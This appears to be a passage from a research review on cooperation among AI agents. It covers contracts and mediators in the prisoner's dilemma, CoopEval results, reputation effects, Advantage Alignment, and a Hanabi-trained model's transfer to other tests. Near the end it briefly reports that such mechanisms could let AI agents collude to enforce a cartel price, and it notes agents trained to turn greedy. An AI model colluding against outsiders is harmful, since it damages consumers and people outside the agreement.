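In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so a player gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

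A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It cooperates for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both have delegated, neither gains by withdrawing, because a player who withdrew and defected would earn 1 point instead of 2.

Repetition favors cooperation here, as it did with tit-for-tat. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the partner never cooperates again after a defection, a player who always cooperates averages 10 points, while one who defects from the start averages 7.

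Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of rule allows cooperation in equilibrium, provided that games with repetition or reputation are expected to last long enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. The large differences in the table therefore depend on which strategies the models chose and how well they designed the contracts and mediators, which they had to propose and vote on themselves.

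Reputation did not promote cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and more information about past partners lowered cooperation further. Jung and colleagues found that models cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, but they gave the models a simple score and a short history in a single-round game. The models may have trouble interpreting longer records.

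The last column of the table comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs gradually become more common. The models don't learn during the simulation. The population becomes more cooperative because models that use the rules badly, such as GPT-4o, become less common. This is good evidence that cooperation can survive competition among these six models, but the simulation doesn't test the rules against an agent trained to find loopholes in them.

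### Why training may still be necessary

Tewolde and colleagues object that fine-tuning for cooperation works only if developers and users choose to deploy cooperative models, since someone who wants an advantage can use a selfish model instead. A well-designed contract works even if everyone is selfish. There is also evidence for contracts across several models from different companies, which none of the training methods has.

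The results of Piche and colleagues give researchers who train models a good reply. Their agents played ten-round games, so they already had the benefit of repetition, but agents trained on their own payoff still became greedy and would score 0 on *CoopEval*'s scale. Advantage Alignment agents playing copies of themselves would score about 0.98 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.61 in Split No-Comm and 0.63 in Trust-and-Split. These scores aren't directly comparable with *CoopEval*'s, because the games and partners differ, but they show that repetition helps only if agents have learned strategies that use it.

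Models also need some skill to benefit from a change in the rules. With mediation, the reasoning version of Gemini scored 0.87 in the mixed population and GPT-4o only 0.24, partly because GPT-4o often failed to delegate its moves. Contracts require an enforcer and something of value that the players can transfer to each other, and two agents in an ordinary conversation may have neither. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation may need targeted training because it doesn't follow from general improvements in ability.

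Neither approach protects people outside the game. Two firms could use a binding contract to enforce a cartel price, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion.

Changing the rules is the better-tested option when a marketplace or other platform controls the interaction and can enforce agreements, while training matters more when nobody can do so. The two could also complement each other, but Tewolde and colleagues leave testing models fine-tuned for cooperation to future work.

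### From Hanabi to other tasks

Training can help outside controlled games only if agents carry over what they learn. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and the team has a limited number of hints for telling each other which cards they hold. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order.

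The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 6,000 samples from games that OpenAI's o3 had played. An LLM judge rated the possible moves, and the reward came from those ratings, so the model didn't play whole games with partners during training.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the model in two settings, called Sherlock and Mycroft. In Sherlock, a program tracks what the hints reveal and adds this information to the prompt, along with strategy advice. In Mycroft, the model must keep its own notes from turn to turn. The scores below are approximate and are calculated from the gains the researchers report.

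| Setting | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 4.8 | **12.3** | **7.5** | 156% |
| Mycroft | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 | **388%** |

The percentage gain was larger in Mycroft, even though the gain in points was smaller, because the untrained model scored so low there. In both settings, the trained model scored about 3 points below o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. Training on imitation of good games helped far less, raising the Sherlock score by about 21%.

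Ramesh and colleagues also ran the trained model on four outside tests. In the Group Guessing Game, ten copies of the model each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the copies are told only whether the total was too high or too low. EventQA has questions about events in long texts, IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

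| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Group Guessing Game, two sets of 200 games | 61.0% and 60.5% | **73.0% and 71.5%** |
| EventQA, longest texts | 37.2% | **43.6%** |
| IFBench, average | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, average | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The gain in the guessing game is probably real, because it appeared in both sets of games. The IFBench difference is within the margin of error, and the mathematics result suggests the training did no harm.

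The improvement in the guessing game could come from better teamwork, but the model also became better at keeping track of information over long texts, which could help it adjust its guesses. A model trained for the same length of time on a task without partners would be a useful comparison. In *SPIRAL*, training on competitive games also improved reasoning.

Hanabi and the guessing game also give every player the same goal, so they measure players' ability to cooperate but not their willingness to cooperate when defecting would earn them a higher score. An agent could become much better at Hanabi and still claim every coin in Trust-and-Split.

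### New partners and independent tests

Cooperative skill may also fail to transfer to new partners. Earlier Hanabi programs scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player games with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models seem to adapt better. In Mycroft, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. When Ramesh and colleagues added one copy of Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini, the mixed teams scored between the two. But they ran this test only on models they had not trained, so it is unclear whether their trained model can work with partners other than its own copies.

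Aharon and colleagues asked models to choose the same answer as another player without communicating. Models from the same family agreed much more often than models from different families, so high scores among copies could partly reflect shared habits that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't have.

Liao and colleagues trained a negotiator to maximize the sum of both players' rewards, and it did worse with people than with copies of itself. Tennant and colleagues found that their moral training carried over to other games, though these were similar to the training game.

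A few other trained systems have also faced tests that their developers did not design:

| Trained system | Outside test | Does it include a social dilemma between players? |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi model | Group Guessing Game | No, all players have the same goal |
| Wang and colleagues' foresight models | Seven γ-Bench games | Some games do, but the scores don't measure exploitation |
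| GTAlign | Mathematics, safety and ambiguous questions | No, there is no second player |
| *SPIRAL* | Reasoning tests | No, there is no second player |

Piche and colleagues tested their Advantage Alignment agents on their own three games and reported no results on an independent benchmark of cooperation. *SODE*'s extortionate programs would test whether the agents resist extortion. In *CoopEval*'s repeated games, the agents would play with models from other developers that have not had this training.
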